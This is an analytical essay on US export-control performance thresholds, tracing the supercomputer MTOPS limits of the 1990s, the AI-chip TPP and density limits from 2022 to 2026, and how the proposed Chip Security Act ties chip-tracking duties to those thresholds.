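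How much that mattered is disputed, because speed is only one of a weapons designer's needs. Simulating a nuclear explosion also takes specialised programs and data from real tests, which few countries have. Designers of the F-22, the most advanced American fighter at the time, reportedly used a Cray supercomputer of only 958 MTOPS, and the designers of the first atomic weapons used slide rules. The bureau told Congress in 1997 that a computer's speed made little difference to weapons design below 7,000 MTOPS. But McLoughlin and Fergusson quote a proliferation expert who thought supercomputers could help China build smaller and more efficient warheads. A country that has already tested weapons can use faster simulation to reduce the number of further tests it needs and to hide its progress.

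L was also hard to determine. By the mid-1990s, buyers could link ordinary workstations into a cluster whose combined rating exceeded the limit. Exporters had to give notice if they knew a part would raise a computer they had already sold above the limit, but this rule did not cover buyers who built a cluster from machines that were each below it. The performance density rule for AI chips addresses a smaller version of this problem.

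### Disagreement over the reasons for the rises

In testimony to a Senate committee in 2000, also titled *Export Controls*, GAO found that the executive branch had not yet clearly stated which security interests the various performance levels protected or shown how countries of military concern could benefit from the computers. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, GAO also found that the administration based its decisions on what was available and had not determined which military applications to control. Neither law nor regulation defined "widely available" or "controllable".

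The bureau's explanations of the 1999 and 2000 limits support this. They discuss the computer market at some length and give an estimate of L, but they do not name any military application or discuss U.

In 1997 the bureau had told Congress, on the administration's behalf, that U made no practical difference once L had passed it. "We cannot control the uncontrollable," its witness said. The bureau argued that controlling the computers used to design weapons would have meant restricting machines that any local shop sold and that factories in Taiwan, Korea and China made by the thousand. Trying to do so would take inspectors away from more important work. The bureau added that American forces increasingly relied on commercial technology, so they needed its makers to earn enough abroad to pay for the next generation.

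The economic part of this argument was weaker than the enforcement part. Of the 1,437 high-performance computers that American producers reported exporting between January 1996 and March 1997, only 91 went to Tier 3 countries. In 2001 China bought 3% of American exports of computers and components, mostly ordinary products that no limit affected. These figures leave out sales that the controls prevented, so they may understate the loss, but they are not evidence that the industry's health depended on the Tier 3 limit.

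The administration was probably right about enforcement, but that did not address GAO's objection. Even when a government can no longer control a machine, it needs to know which applications the limit used to protect, so that it can protect them in another way or prepare for a rival to have them. Each increase looks like a routine adjustment if only L is on record, whereas having U on record as well lets anyone see when a limit has stopped protecting an application.

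When President Clinton announced the 85,000 MTOPS level in 2001, he said he favoured ending export controls on high-performance computers because no meaningful standard existed. He kept the controls because the defence act required them, and recommended that the next administration seek its repeal.

### A new measure in 2006

Between December 2000 and April 2001, reports by GAO, the Defense Science Board and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called on the government to drop MTOPS. GAO objected that the measure depended on a processor's clock rate and ignored the time a computer takes to fetch data from memory and the quality of the links between its parts. The think tank argued that no measure could capture the power of clusters and networks. The Defense Science Board preferred to control software. Defenders of MTOPS replied that it gave everyone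 a common way to classify computers, that officials could raise the limit as technology advanced, and that an imperfect measure was better than none.

The government replaced the formula five years later. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2006), formerly the Bureau of Export Administration, described two main faults in the old one. It counted operations on short numbers, which cheap processors had become very good at because these operations are useful for sound and video. This overstated a computer's capacity for scientific work by up to a factor of two. The formula also rated clusters of ordinary processors too highly compared with vector computers, specialised machines that apply one instruction to a series of numbers and that were better at some important military tasks. Raising the limit could not correct either fault, because a higher limit would have freed vector machines from control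 along with ordinary ones.

The new measure, adjusted peak performance (APP), counts only operations on double-precision (64-bit) floating-point numbers. It multiplies their rate by 0.9 for vector processors and by 0.3 for others. The result is in weighted teraflops (trillions of operations per second). The 190,000 MTOPS limit became 0.75 weighted teraflops. A vector computer reached the new limit at about 0.83 trillion operations per second (0.75 / 0.9). Other computers reached it at 2.5 trillion (0.75 / 0.3), so they could be three times as fast before their exporters needed a licence.

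The weights roughly approximated how the two kinds of computer compared across a range of applications. Officials had considered other measures, including a count of processors and formulas that included memory and the connections between processors. They rejected these because the terms were too hard to define or the calculation needed even more confidential data from manufacturers than MTOPS had.

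The bureau gave more reasons for the 0.75 level than it had for the limits of 1999 and 2000. It cited benchmark tests and purchasing by the Departments of Defense and Energy, the government's ability to control the most advanced machines, and what Tier 3 countries could already achieve. The last reason made the new limit partly rival-pegged, since officials considered the Chinese clusters on a public ranking of the world's 500 fastest computers. For software and technical knowledge, they set a lower level of 0.04, putting it just above the 0.0384 processor that chip manufacturers expected to be making by the end of 2007.

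Changing the measure took much longer than changing a cutoff. The Defense and Energy departments did their assessment in 2004. The United States proposed the change to the other Wassenaar members in April 2005, and they agreed in December. The President reported to Congress in February 2006, and the rule took effect on April 24. Its immediate effect was small. The bureau expected licence applications for high-performance computers to fall by 90% over the next six months, which meant six fewer applications.

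While converting the old numbers, officials found an obsolete exemption that earlier revisions had missed. Exports of sensitive goods to military or police buyers in countries that the United States regarded as sponsors of terrorism required advance notice to Congress, but computers of up to 500 MTOPS were exempt. This exemption had covered nothing since 1998, when the general control level rose from 260 to 2,000 MTOPS and computers that slow were no longer under the relevant controls. Revisions are more likely to miss an instance of a number when it appears in many places in the regulations.

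The bureau deliberately kept another old cutoff, the one for countries under the strictest controls. It had been 6 MTOPS, roughly the speed of the 1985 Intel 386 processor. The bureau converted it to 0.00001 weighted teraflops. By 2006 this cutoff covered practically every computer on sale, which suited a policy of near-total embargo.

In 2006 officials left operations on short numbers out of the new formula, APP, because they inflated the ratings of cheap processors without helping much with scientific work. AI models now do most of their arithmetic on numbers of 16 bits or fewer, which APP does not count, so the current limits on AI chips use TPP.

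## The US performance limit on AI chips, 2022 to 2026

On September 16, 2022, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, announced a new aim for American technology controls. He said the United States had previously followed a "sliding scale", trying to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors (Sullivan 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). He now wanted as large a lead as possible in technologies on which many others depend, such as advanced logic and memory chips. Kevin Wolf, a former Commerce Department official, called the speech "transformational" in ChinaTalk's *New Chip Export Controls Explained*. Three weeks after the speech, the government issued a performance limit on AI chips, and its main threshold is still in force.

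A sliding scale is a cutoff tied to the most advanced chips, but without a written formula. NVIDIA releases a new generation of data-centre chips about every two years. If a rival must stay two generations behind, it can buy the H100 once Rubin is on sale, and the B200 once Rubin's successor is. Today such a limit would fall between the H100 and the B200, and it would rise with the next flagship chip.

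A fixed limit suits a government that wants the largest possible lead over a rival, because the gap between the limit and the best American chips widens without any further decision. Under that aim, the release of a faster chip is no reason to sell the rival an older one. In 2022, officials set the limit at a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800, which was 30% of the TPP of the H100, the best American chip at the time. Four years later, the same limit is 13% of the B200's TPP and 3.4% of that of Rubin, now the best American chip.

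Taken literally, the new aim would justify a limit of zero. It also doesn't address how sales affect the rival's own chipmaking. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* describes a common criticism that the controls would give Chinese chip designers the domestic customers they could not win while NVIDIA and AMD were selling in China, along with the money to catch up. If that is right, a very low limit could eventually shorten the lead. The Trump administration relied on a similar argument when it loosened the controls in 2025.

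### The October 2022 rule and the chips designed around it

The first restrictions came in letters to individual companies. In a filing of August 31, 2022, NVIDIA told investors that it now needed a licence to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China, and that this put about $400 million of sales in the coming quarter at risk.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) turned the letters into a general rule. It created category 3A090 and took effect in stages between October 7 and October 21. Exporters needed a licence to send chips in this category to China, and officials would review most applications under a presumption of denial, meaning they would normally refuse. CNAS's *The Illusion of Controls* (2023) describes the rule's purpose as freezing China's advanced chip production and supercomputing.

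The category covered a chip only if it met two tests. Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of those operations, had to reach 4,800, and its connections to other chips had to carry at least 600 gigabytes per second, counting both directions. Officials had in effect drawn the limit around NVIDIA's A100, the flagship of 2020, which was then two years old. The A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives 4,992, and its connections carry exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

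The rule included a connection test because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so a chip with slow connections is less useful for training than its arithmetic speed suggests. But the rule covered only chips that met both tests, so a manufacturer could avoid it by reducing either arithmetic speed or connection speed. Within about a month, NVIDIA introduced the A800, with connections cut to 400 gigabytes per second. In March 2023 it added the H800, which had similarly reduced connections but the same 8-bit speed as the H100. The H800's TPP was more than three times the performance line, and Chinese companies could buy it without a licence.

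The H800's slower connections turned out to be a modest handicap. In December 2024, the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that it had trained V3, then one of the best models with published weights, on 2,048 H800s.

### The October 2023 revision

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) rewrote the category. The bureau had learned that some chips not covered by the 2022 rule were nearly as good for training AI models as the chips it covered. The new rule removed the connection test. In a reply to one commenter, the bureau wrote that it had kept the test, but the new definitions list only TPP and performance density. The rule also adopted TPP as the name and formula for the performance measure, after companies complained that the word "operations" had no consistent meaning in the industry.

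Removing the connection test was enough to cover the H800. The bureau also added performance density as a criterion to stop buyers from combining smaller chips instead. The new limits had two tiers.

| Tier | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

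The 5.92 figure is close to the old limit expressed as a density. A chip the size of the H100, 814 square millimetres, would have a TPP of 4,819 at that density. Chips below 1,600 TPP are outside the category whatever their density.

Exporters needed a licence to ship data-centre chips in the upper tier, and applications for China faced a presumption of denial. For chips in the lower tier, an exporter could instead notify the bureau and wait 25 days to learn whether the shipment could go ahead.

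NVIDIA responded with three data-centre chips for China. Based on their published speeds and sizes, each was within 4% of a threshold that would have put it in the category.

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Nearest line |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 2,400 TPP, missed by 1.3% |
| L20 | 1,912 | 3.1 | Density of 3.2, missed by about 2% |
| L2 | 1,544 | 5.2 | 1,600 TPP, missed by 3.5% |

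*Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam 2026) describes the H20 as a chip NVIDIA designed specifically to fall below the limits. Its TPP is 15% of the H100's, but its memory bandwidth is higher, at 4.0 terabytes per second against 3.35. The limits did not count memory bandwidth, so they understated how useful the H20 was for running language models.

### The RTX 4090

The GeForce RTX 4090, NVIDIA's best gaming card of its generation, went on sale on October 12, 2022, in the same week as the first rule. Its TPP is about 5,290, 10% above the limit of 4,800. The fixed limit was therefore below the top of the consumer market in its first month, before any later gains in hardware performance. Only the connection test kept the card outside the rule, because gaming cards lack the fast links of data-centre chips. When the bureau dropped the test to cover the H800, it also brought the RTX 4090 into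 the upper tier. NVIDIA's filing of October 17, 2023, listed the card among the products the new rule affected.

The bureau had foreseen this and created a milder procedure, License Exception Notified Advanced Computing, which it introduced under a heading about "consumer-grade" chips with AI capabilities. The exception covered the lower tier and chips above 4,800 TPP that were not designed or marketed for data centres. An exporter could send an RTX 4090 to China without a licence if it had a written purchase order, notified the bureau in advance and received no objection within 25 days. One notice could cover several shipments under the same order. Sales to military users remained barred. In the late 1990s, exporters had followed a similar procedure, with a ten-day wait, to sell desktop computers to India.

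For many other countries, exporters did not have to notify anyone. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024) later moved those cases into a separate exception.

Even a light procedure is awkward for a product that shops sell to hobbyists, and officials could still object. In late December 2023 NVIDIA announced the RTX 4090 D for the Chinese market, with 11% fewer processing cores than the RTX 4090 and a TPP of about 4,710, just under the limit. It did the same with the next generation. The RTX 5090, released in January 2025, is 40% above the limit, while its Chinese version, the RTX 5090 D, has a TPP of 4,750.

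### The data-centre exclusion

The density test would have covered many more gaming cards if it had applied to every chip. Gaming chips are made in advanced factories and do a lot of arithmetic for their size, so even ordinary ones have a density above 5.92. The figures below are calculated from NVIDIA's published speeds and approximate chip sizes.

| Gaming card | Year | TPP | Performance density | Inside category 3A090? |
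|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4070 | 2023 | 1,864 | 6.3 | No, because of the exclusion |
| RTX 4080 | 2022 | 3,120 | 8.2 | No, because of the exclusion |
| RTX 4090 | 2022 | 5,290 | 8.7 | Yes |
| RTX 5070 | 2025 | 1,976 | 7.5 | No, because of the exclusion |
| RTX 5080 | 2025 | 3,602 | 9.5 | No, because of the exclusion |
| RTX 5090 | 2025 | 6,704 | 8.9 | Yes |

The exclusion, set out in a note to the category, applies to non-data-centre chips with a TPP below 4,800. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained that the note was meant to ensure that the new limits would not "increasingly control" such chips in future. The bureau had recognised that a fixed cutoff covers more chips as performance improves, and it tried to deal with this without indexing the number.

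However, the exclusion stops at 4,800 TPP, so it only delays the problem. Reaching that line would take 33% more TPP than the RTX 5080 has. TPP rose by just 15% between the RTX 4080 and the RTX 5080, which came out a little over two years apart, and at that pace cards of this class would reach 4,800 in 2029. If their TPP doubled every 18 months, as it roughly does at the frontier, they would need only about seven months from the RTX 5080. In the same rule, the bureau asked the public how it could refine the limits to leave out more chips that are of no use for training large AI systems.

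The exclusion depends on the use a manufacturer intends and advertises for a chip, which is harder to check than the chip's speed. The same silicon can go into a gaming card or a server card, and buyers can use a gaming card for AI however it is marketed. Tom's Hardware reported in November 2023 that Chinese workshops were stripping RTX 4090s and rebuilding them with coolers suited to AI servers. A company could also sell a chip as a gaming product while expecting most buyers to run AI models on it. The 4,800 ceiling limits how much computing power each such chip can provide, so it is worth having even though it will eventually cover real gaming cards.

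In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) added another note to the upper tier, shifting the burden of proof for chips made to another company's design. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026) explains that factories must now presume that certain advanced logic chips belong in that tier and are meant for data centres, unless the designer has approved or authorised status or someone can rebut the presumption. A November 2026 rule reduced the ways to rebut it, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based. For these chips, the exclusion therefore depends partly on who designed them as well as on what they are for.

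### The H20 and the cost of acting without notice

In April 2025 the government restricted exports of the H20 without changing category 3A090, although the chip was still below every published TPP and density limit. According to NVIDIA's filing of April 15, officials told the company on April 9 that it needed a licence to export to China the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. They said the requirement addressed the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. On April 14 they added that the requirement would last indefinitely.

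NVIDIA at first expected charges of up to $5.5 billion for stock it could not sell and supplies it had promised to buy. In its quarterly report, it recorded a charge of $4.5 billion, about a tenth of its $44.1 billion revenue for the quarter. The charge was lower than expected because NVIDIA could reuse some of the materials. That quarter, the company sold $4.6 billion of H20 chips before the restriction and could not ship another $2.5 billion. It expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the next quarter.

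NVIDIA would have lost future sales under the restriction however much warning it had received. The $4.5 billion charge is closer to what the lack of warning cost, since a company with six months' notice could have sold its inventory and cancelled orders for parts. The charge was this large because NVIDIA had designed the H20 to fit one country's limits and had few other customers for it.

In 2023, a commenter asked the Bureau of Industry and Security for longer delays before rules took effect. The bureau agreed that delays help companies comply, but argued that six months' notice of the 2022 rule would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire chipmaking equipment and stockpile parts for supercomputers. It had consulted its industry advisory committees before the 2022 rule, and it invited public comments after publication so that it could correct mistakes.

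NVIDIA's H20 sales support the argument that advance notice allows stockpiling. The company sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the first 72 days of the quarter, or about $64 million a day. At that rate, 30 days' notice would have let another $1.9 billion of chips reach China, and 180 days, the period Congress once imposed for computers, would have let through $11.5 billion. Buyers who knew of the deadline would probably have ordered more. The stock that caused NVIDIA's charge consisted largely of chips the government wanted to keep out of China, so notice long enough to spare the company that charge would have defeated much of the restriction's purpose.

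This conflict arises only when a limit becomes stricter. Buyers have no reason to stockpile before a limit rises, and the long waits for increases in the 1990s were simply a cost to manufacturers. Regulators could therefore give generous notice of changes under an index that only raises the limit.

The US government has given companies very little notice of changes to its AI chip rules. The 2023 revision was due to take effect after 30 days, but six days after its release the government told NVIDIA that it applied immediately to data-centre chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more, according to a company filing. The January 2025 rule on chip factories gave companies 15 days to comply with its new requirements.

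By Khawam's account, the administration reversed the April 2025 decision in July, and China then directed its companies not to buy the H20, citing security concerns. NVIDIA reported no H20 sales to customers in China for the quarter that ended in July. Because the policy changed in both April and July, a manufacturer that had planned around either the published limits or the April ban would have been wrong.

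### The January 2026 rule

According to JD Supra, President Trump announced on December 8, 2025, that NVIDIA could sell the H200, and AMD the comparable MI325X, to China if they paid the US government a 25% fee. The Bureau of Industry and Security implemented the decision on January 15, 2026, with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on publication without a prior comment period.

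For exports from the United States to China, the rule replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review if a chip has

- a TPP below 21,000
- a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second

The H200 has a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800. The MI325X, at about 20,900 and 6,000, is just under the TPP limit. As in 2022, officials had set the limits to fit existing products. They also restricted the policy to chips already on sale in the United States when the rule came out, which makes it harder for a manufacturer to qualify by designing a new chip just below the limits.

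An applicant must certify that American customers will not face delays and that production for China will not take factory capacity from them. The total TPP of a product shipped to China may not exceed half of what the company has shipped to American customers for use in the United States. The Chinese buyer must screen its users and secure the chips, and the applicant must list remote users in China and seven other places. Before each shipment, an independent American laboratory must test a sample and confirm the chips' specifications. Sales for military use remain prohibited.

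The cap of one half is a kind of index on quantity instead of performance, because it rises automatically as American purchases of the same chip rise. Khawam reports that it would allow nearly 900,000 H200-equivalent chips, about twice what Chinese factories were expected to produce in 2026. He also cites Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, who doubted that officials could verify the certifications, since a buyer can move chips once they are in China. The laboratory test covers only a chip's performance, so it can't show where the chip goes afterwards.

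The rule amended only the licensing policy, which determines how officials treat licence applications. It did not change category 3A090, which sets out which chips need a licence. As in 2025, a company that ships an H200 to China without a licence breaks the law. Officials can refuse any application, and they still apply a presumption of denial to faster chips, to shipments that reach China from other countries, and to Chinese-owned companies outside China.

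The distinction matters for any other law that uses the category to define which chips it covers. If Congress required location verification for chips in category 3A090, the requirement would cover the H200 whether officials were approving or refusing its export. For a manufacturer deciding what to produce, the licensing policy may matter more than the category, and the government can change that policy quickly.

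Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler said in a Bureau of Industry and Security press release that export controls "should evolve with changes in technology". That is close to the sliding scale that Sullivan had rejected. The H200 was one generation behind NVIDIA's best chip when the rule came out, and it is two behind now that Rubin is out. But the administration had different reasons. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for Huawei and other Chinese firms to take the market. The new limit of 21,000 TPP also has no formula or review date for updating it. It was 58% of the B200's TPP and is 15% of Rubin's, so it is falling behind the frontier just as the limit it partly replaced did.

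### The November 2026 rule

The latest rule took effect on November 19, 2026. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), it is meant to prevent companies from avoiding the export limits by renting computing power in third countries. The bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also extends the licence requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of smuggling. It formally repeals the AI diffusion rule of January 2025, which the government never enforced.

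Morrison Foerster list no change to the TPP and density cutoffs but describe a new cutoff for whole data centres. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP in total to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres that work as a single linked system count together, so an operator cannot avoid the cutoff by dividing one large facility into several small ones. Operators already above the cutoff have 90 days to obtain a licence.

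This number is also fixed, so it takes fewer chips to reach it as chips improve. It is equivalent to 758 H100s, 333 B200s or 86 Rubins. A single rack of 72 Rubins totals about 10 million, so a second rack takes an operator past the cutoff, and one rack of the next generation may be enough.

### How far the limit was fixed

The figure of 4,800 has not changed since October 2022, although the Bureau of Industry and Security has changed nearly all the rules around it. No clause requires officials to review the figure on a given date, but the law behind the controls requires them to evaluate the controls' effects continually. In 2023 the bureau acknowledged that performance parameters might need re-evaluation over time.

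| From | Main change | Fastest NVIDIA data-centre chip for China | Its TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 4,800 line with connection test | H800 (from March 2023) | 15,832 |
| October 2023 | Connection test removed, density added | H20 | 2,368 |
| April 2025 | Letter restricts the H20 | H20 blocked | |
| July 2025 | Government agrees to allow the H20 | H20, with a licence | 2,368 |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review | H200, if officials approve | 15,832 |

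The TPP of the best chip that NVIDIA could offer China fell by more than five-sixths and then returned to exactly its earlier level, while the category's cutoff stayed at 4,800. Officials made these changes through a new test, a private letter and a different standard for licence reviews. A law forbidding them to change the cutoff would not have prevented any of these changes.

The limit has worked much more like a fixed cutoff for gaming cards. NVIDIA's two best gaming cards for the Chinese market were released more than a year apart, and both are within 2% of the limit, even though the TPP of the best data-centre chip more than doubled between the two generations.

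## The Chip Security Act and which chips must carry governance features

The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require exporters of advanced AI chips to provide some way of checking whether the chips have gone to China or another forbidden destination. The bill contains no performance figure of its own and takes its coverage mainly from Category 3A090, which is used to determine which chips need an export licence. The officials who set the 3A090 cutoff would therefore also decide which chips must carry governance features.

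Eight House members from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act on May 15, 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version on March 26, 2026. Its chairman, Brian Mast, said in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that a country exporting advanced AI chips needs confidence that they will not reach the Chinese military. In June the bill's sponsor, Representative Bill Huizenga, offered another version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

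The Chip Security Act had not become law by December 5, 2026. The House passed its defence bill on July 22 (Ripon Advance, *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*, 2026). Earlier that month, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) described plans to add the Act and two other export-control bills to the Senate's version. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that leaders of both chambers then agreed to include all three, and that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, gave it on December 3. The final text had not appeared by December 4, and it may differ from Huizenga's June amendment.

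### What exporters would have to do

The June amendment requires a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip that a company exports, re-exports from one foreign country to another, or transfers within a foreign country. The mechanism must allow reliable verification of whether the chip has gone illegally to a "destination of concern". These destinations are the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and any others the Secretary of Commerce names.

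A mechanism does not have to be part of the chip. The amendment lists several options:

- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site
- periodic attestations by an American company, or another entity that the Secretary considers reliable, that it can account for all the chips
- location checks in which the chip exchanges timed signals with a trusted server
- any other method that the Secretary finds can show with significant confidence that a chip has not been diverted

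Only the signal-based check is clearly a governance feature, if that means a function in the chip or its software. The Secretary can require different mechanisms for different regions and companies.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, assessed five kinds of location verification, including video inspections and inventory software. Tavenner (2026) interviewed Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*. The researchers judged whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and only physical inspections and signal-based checks met all four criteria. They then compared costs in more than 10 million simulated scenarios. Inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than signal-based checks, although Feldgoise said that signal-based checks also have serious limitations.

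A buyer who knows when an inspection will happen could also move evidence of smuggling off the site beforehand. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, points out that the bill calls for "periodic" audits but does not require surprise ones. The Secretary could still require short notice in the regulations.

The duty falls on companies that design chips. Factories that only make chips to another company's design are exempt, and so are chips inside the United States. A smuggler could therefore buy a chip without the mechanism there and take it abroad. A company might find it simpler to install the same software on every chip it sells, which would close much of this gap, but the amendment doesn't require it.

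### How the bill decides which chips it covers

The amendment covers products in category 3A090 and in its companion, 4A090, which is for computers that contain 3A090 chips. It also covers products in entries whose numbers end in "z". These products appear elsewhere in the export control list for another reason, such as encryption, but also reach the performance levels in 3A090 or 4A090. The amendment also covers "other functionally equivalent or substantially similar items".

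That last phrase is broader than the one in an earlier version. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a marked-up replacement text from July 2025, extended coverage to products under any entry that succeeded or closely resembled the listed ones. This would have kept the law working if officials renumbered the list. Under the 2026 wording, equivalence is between the products themselves, so the Secretary could perhaps apply it to a chip designed to fall just below the cutoff. NVIDIA's H20, for example, missed the category by 1.3%. But the amendment has no test of equivalence, so a manufacturer with a chip slightly below the cutoff would have to guess whether the law covers it or ask the Commerce Department.

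The amendment excludes three kinds of product:

- chips not designed or marketed for data centres
- central processing units and similar general-purpose processors
- network switch chips, which mainly direct traffic between computers

The bill's exclusion for chips not designed or marketed for data centres has no upper performance limit, while the one in category 3A090 stops at 4,800 TPP. NVIDIA's RTX 5090 gaming card, with a TPP of 6,704, is therefore in category 3A090 but would not need a governance feature. This protects hobbyists and gaming companies however fast gaming cards become. The exclusion would also cover the RTX 4090s that Chinese workshops have rebuilt for AI servers, unless the Secretary found that NVIDIA had designed or marketed them for data centres.

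If the cutoffs in category 3A090 stay fixed, the bill's coverage will depend less and less on a chip's performance and more on its product type. A successor to NVIDIA's L2, a small data-centre chip for China, would need only 4% more TPP to enter the category's lower tier, and the frontier improves by that much in about a month. Unless manufacturers deliberately limit performance, almost every new AI chip for data centres will be in the category within a few years.

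Under the June amendment, the Secretary "shall routinely modify" the definition to ensure that only products designed or marketed for data centres are subject to the duty. The July 2025 draft merely "authorized" the Secretary to modify it for a similar purpose. The June amendment sets no interval for these changes. It allows for narrowing the definition, but gives the Secretary no clear power to put back a data-centre chip that has left category 3A090.

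### What happens when category 3A090 changes

The Commerce Department can loosen or tighten its restrictions on chip sales in several ways, not all of which would affect the requirement that chips carry governance features. The table shows how the June amendment would apply to two past decisions and a hypothetical one.

| Trade decision | How officials make it | Effect on the governance duty |
|---|---|---|
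| Restrict the H20 (April 2025) | Letter to NVIDIA | The H20 stays below the category, so the duty probably does not apply |
| Consider H200 sales to China (January 2026) | New policy for reviewing licences | The H200 stays in the category, so the duty applies |
| Stop controlling chips below 21,000 TPP (hypothetical) | Higher TPP and density cutoffs in 3A090 | The H100, H200 and MI325X leave the category, and the duty no longer applies |

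In the hypothetical case, officials might raise the cutoffs to help American companies compete with Huawei, without making any finding about smuggling. But all three chips would lose the governance requirement in every foreign country, including those that smugglers use as staging points. The phrase "functionally equivalent" might allow the Secretary to keep the requirement for some of them, but the Secretary's own department would have just decided that these chips were no longer advanced enough to control.

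If officials instead lowered the cutoffs to keep more chips from China, the duty would extend to less powerful data-centre chips everywhere. Their makers would have to provide location checks even for chips sold to France or Japan.

There is a reasonable argument for using one cutoff for both purposes. The mechanism exists to detect illegal diversion, and diversion is illegal only if the law restricts where the chip may go. If the government lets anyone sell the H100 to China, there is less reason to check whether an H100 in Malaysia has moved there. One cutoff also means companies only have to classify each chip once. And a law that refers to 3A090 has no number of its own that could become obsolete, as the forgotten 500 MTOPS exemption did.

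Some export restrictions still apply after a chip leaves 3A090, which weakens the argument. The United States restricts sales of much less advanced electronics to Iran, North Korea and Russia, and a location check could still help detect diversion to those countries. Policy can also change back, as it did within months for the H20. If officials raised the cutoffs in 3A090 for two years and then lowered them, companies could export large numbers of chips with no security mechanism in the meantime. The government could restore the licence requirement for new sales in a day, but finding the chips already abroad would be much harder.

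The two rules also differ in cost. Refusing a licence costs the manufacturer the whole sale, so a government may want to refuse only for the most powerful chips. A software location check costs much less per chip, so it makes sense to require one for some chips that are not worth banning, particularly since a buyer can replace one fast chip with several slower ones. This suggests a lower cutoff for governance features than for export bans. The current category is low enough for both, but only because officials have left it at 4,800 TPP and used licensing policy to relax restrictions on sales.

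Earlier proposals linked the two rules differently. *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, a 2024 RAND working paper by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues, considered technical features that could exempt chips from categories 3A090 and 4A090. A manufacturer would add a feature to escape the licence requirement, whereas the Chip Security Act would require one because the chip was in the category. Both approaches depend on the same cutoff. Once a chip falls below it, the manufacturer no longer needs the exemption and has no reason to include the feature. *Secure, Governable Chips*, a CNAS report from the same year by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, also concentrated on chips for data centres, as the bill does.

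Congress could keep the cross-reference without letting a trade decision automatically reduce the duty. The law could refer to category 3A090 as it stood on a particular date. This would give the governance duty its own fixed cutoff and keep the H100 covered, but it would not reflect later improvements in how officials define AI chips. Alternatively, the law could follow the current category but keep the duty in force for any chip that leaves it until the Secretary separately finds that tracking is no longer useful. The second option seems better to me because the government would still have one list to maintain and would have to give a reason before it stopped tracking a chip.

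### Chips already sold

The basic duty applies when a chip crosses a border or changes owners abroad. An H100 exported in 2024 would need no mechanism as long as the same owner kept it in the same place. If the owner sold it to another foreign company, the duty would then apply. Because audits and attestations count as mechanisms, the owner could comply even if the chip's software did not support location checks.

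Raising the cutoff could instead leave the Secretary unable to track chips that have already been exported. Suppose a company exports an H200 with location software in 2028, and officials raise the category 3A090 cutoff above the H200 in 2029. The amendment does not state whether the owner must keep the software running. It lets the Secretary verify the location of "covered" products and keep a record of them, but the H200 would no longer be covered, so the Secretary would probably lose the power to verify its location and the means to keep its record up to date. A sentence in the law could prevent this by basing coverage on the chip's status on the day of export.

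If officials lowered the cutoff instead, the power to verify locations would extend to newly covered chips already abroad, but most of those chips would have no mechanism to make verification easy.

Another reason to keep good records of older chips, according to Rehman, is that verifying a future AI treaty might require them. The bill allows the Secretary to keep such records but does not require it.

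### The timetable and the time it takes to design a chip

All the bill's deadlines run from the day it becomes law. The dates in the table apply if the President signs it on December 20, 2026.

| Step | Deadline | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Report to Congress on suitable mechanisms | 210 days | July 18, 2027 |
| Proposed rule | 270 days | September 16, 2027 |
| Final rule, and start of the duty | One year | December 20, 2027 |
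| First assessment of better mechanisms | Two years | December 20, 2028 |
| Last of three further annual assessments | Five years | December 20, 2031 |

The proposed rule is due 60 days after the report, and the final rule 95 days after that. In those 95 days, the department would have to collect public comments and revise the rule. The final rule and the duty have the same deadline, so if the department used all its time, manufacturers would have no lead time between the final wording and the date they had to comply.

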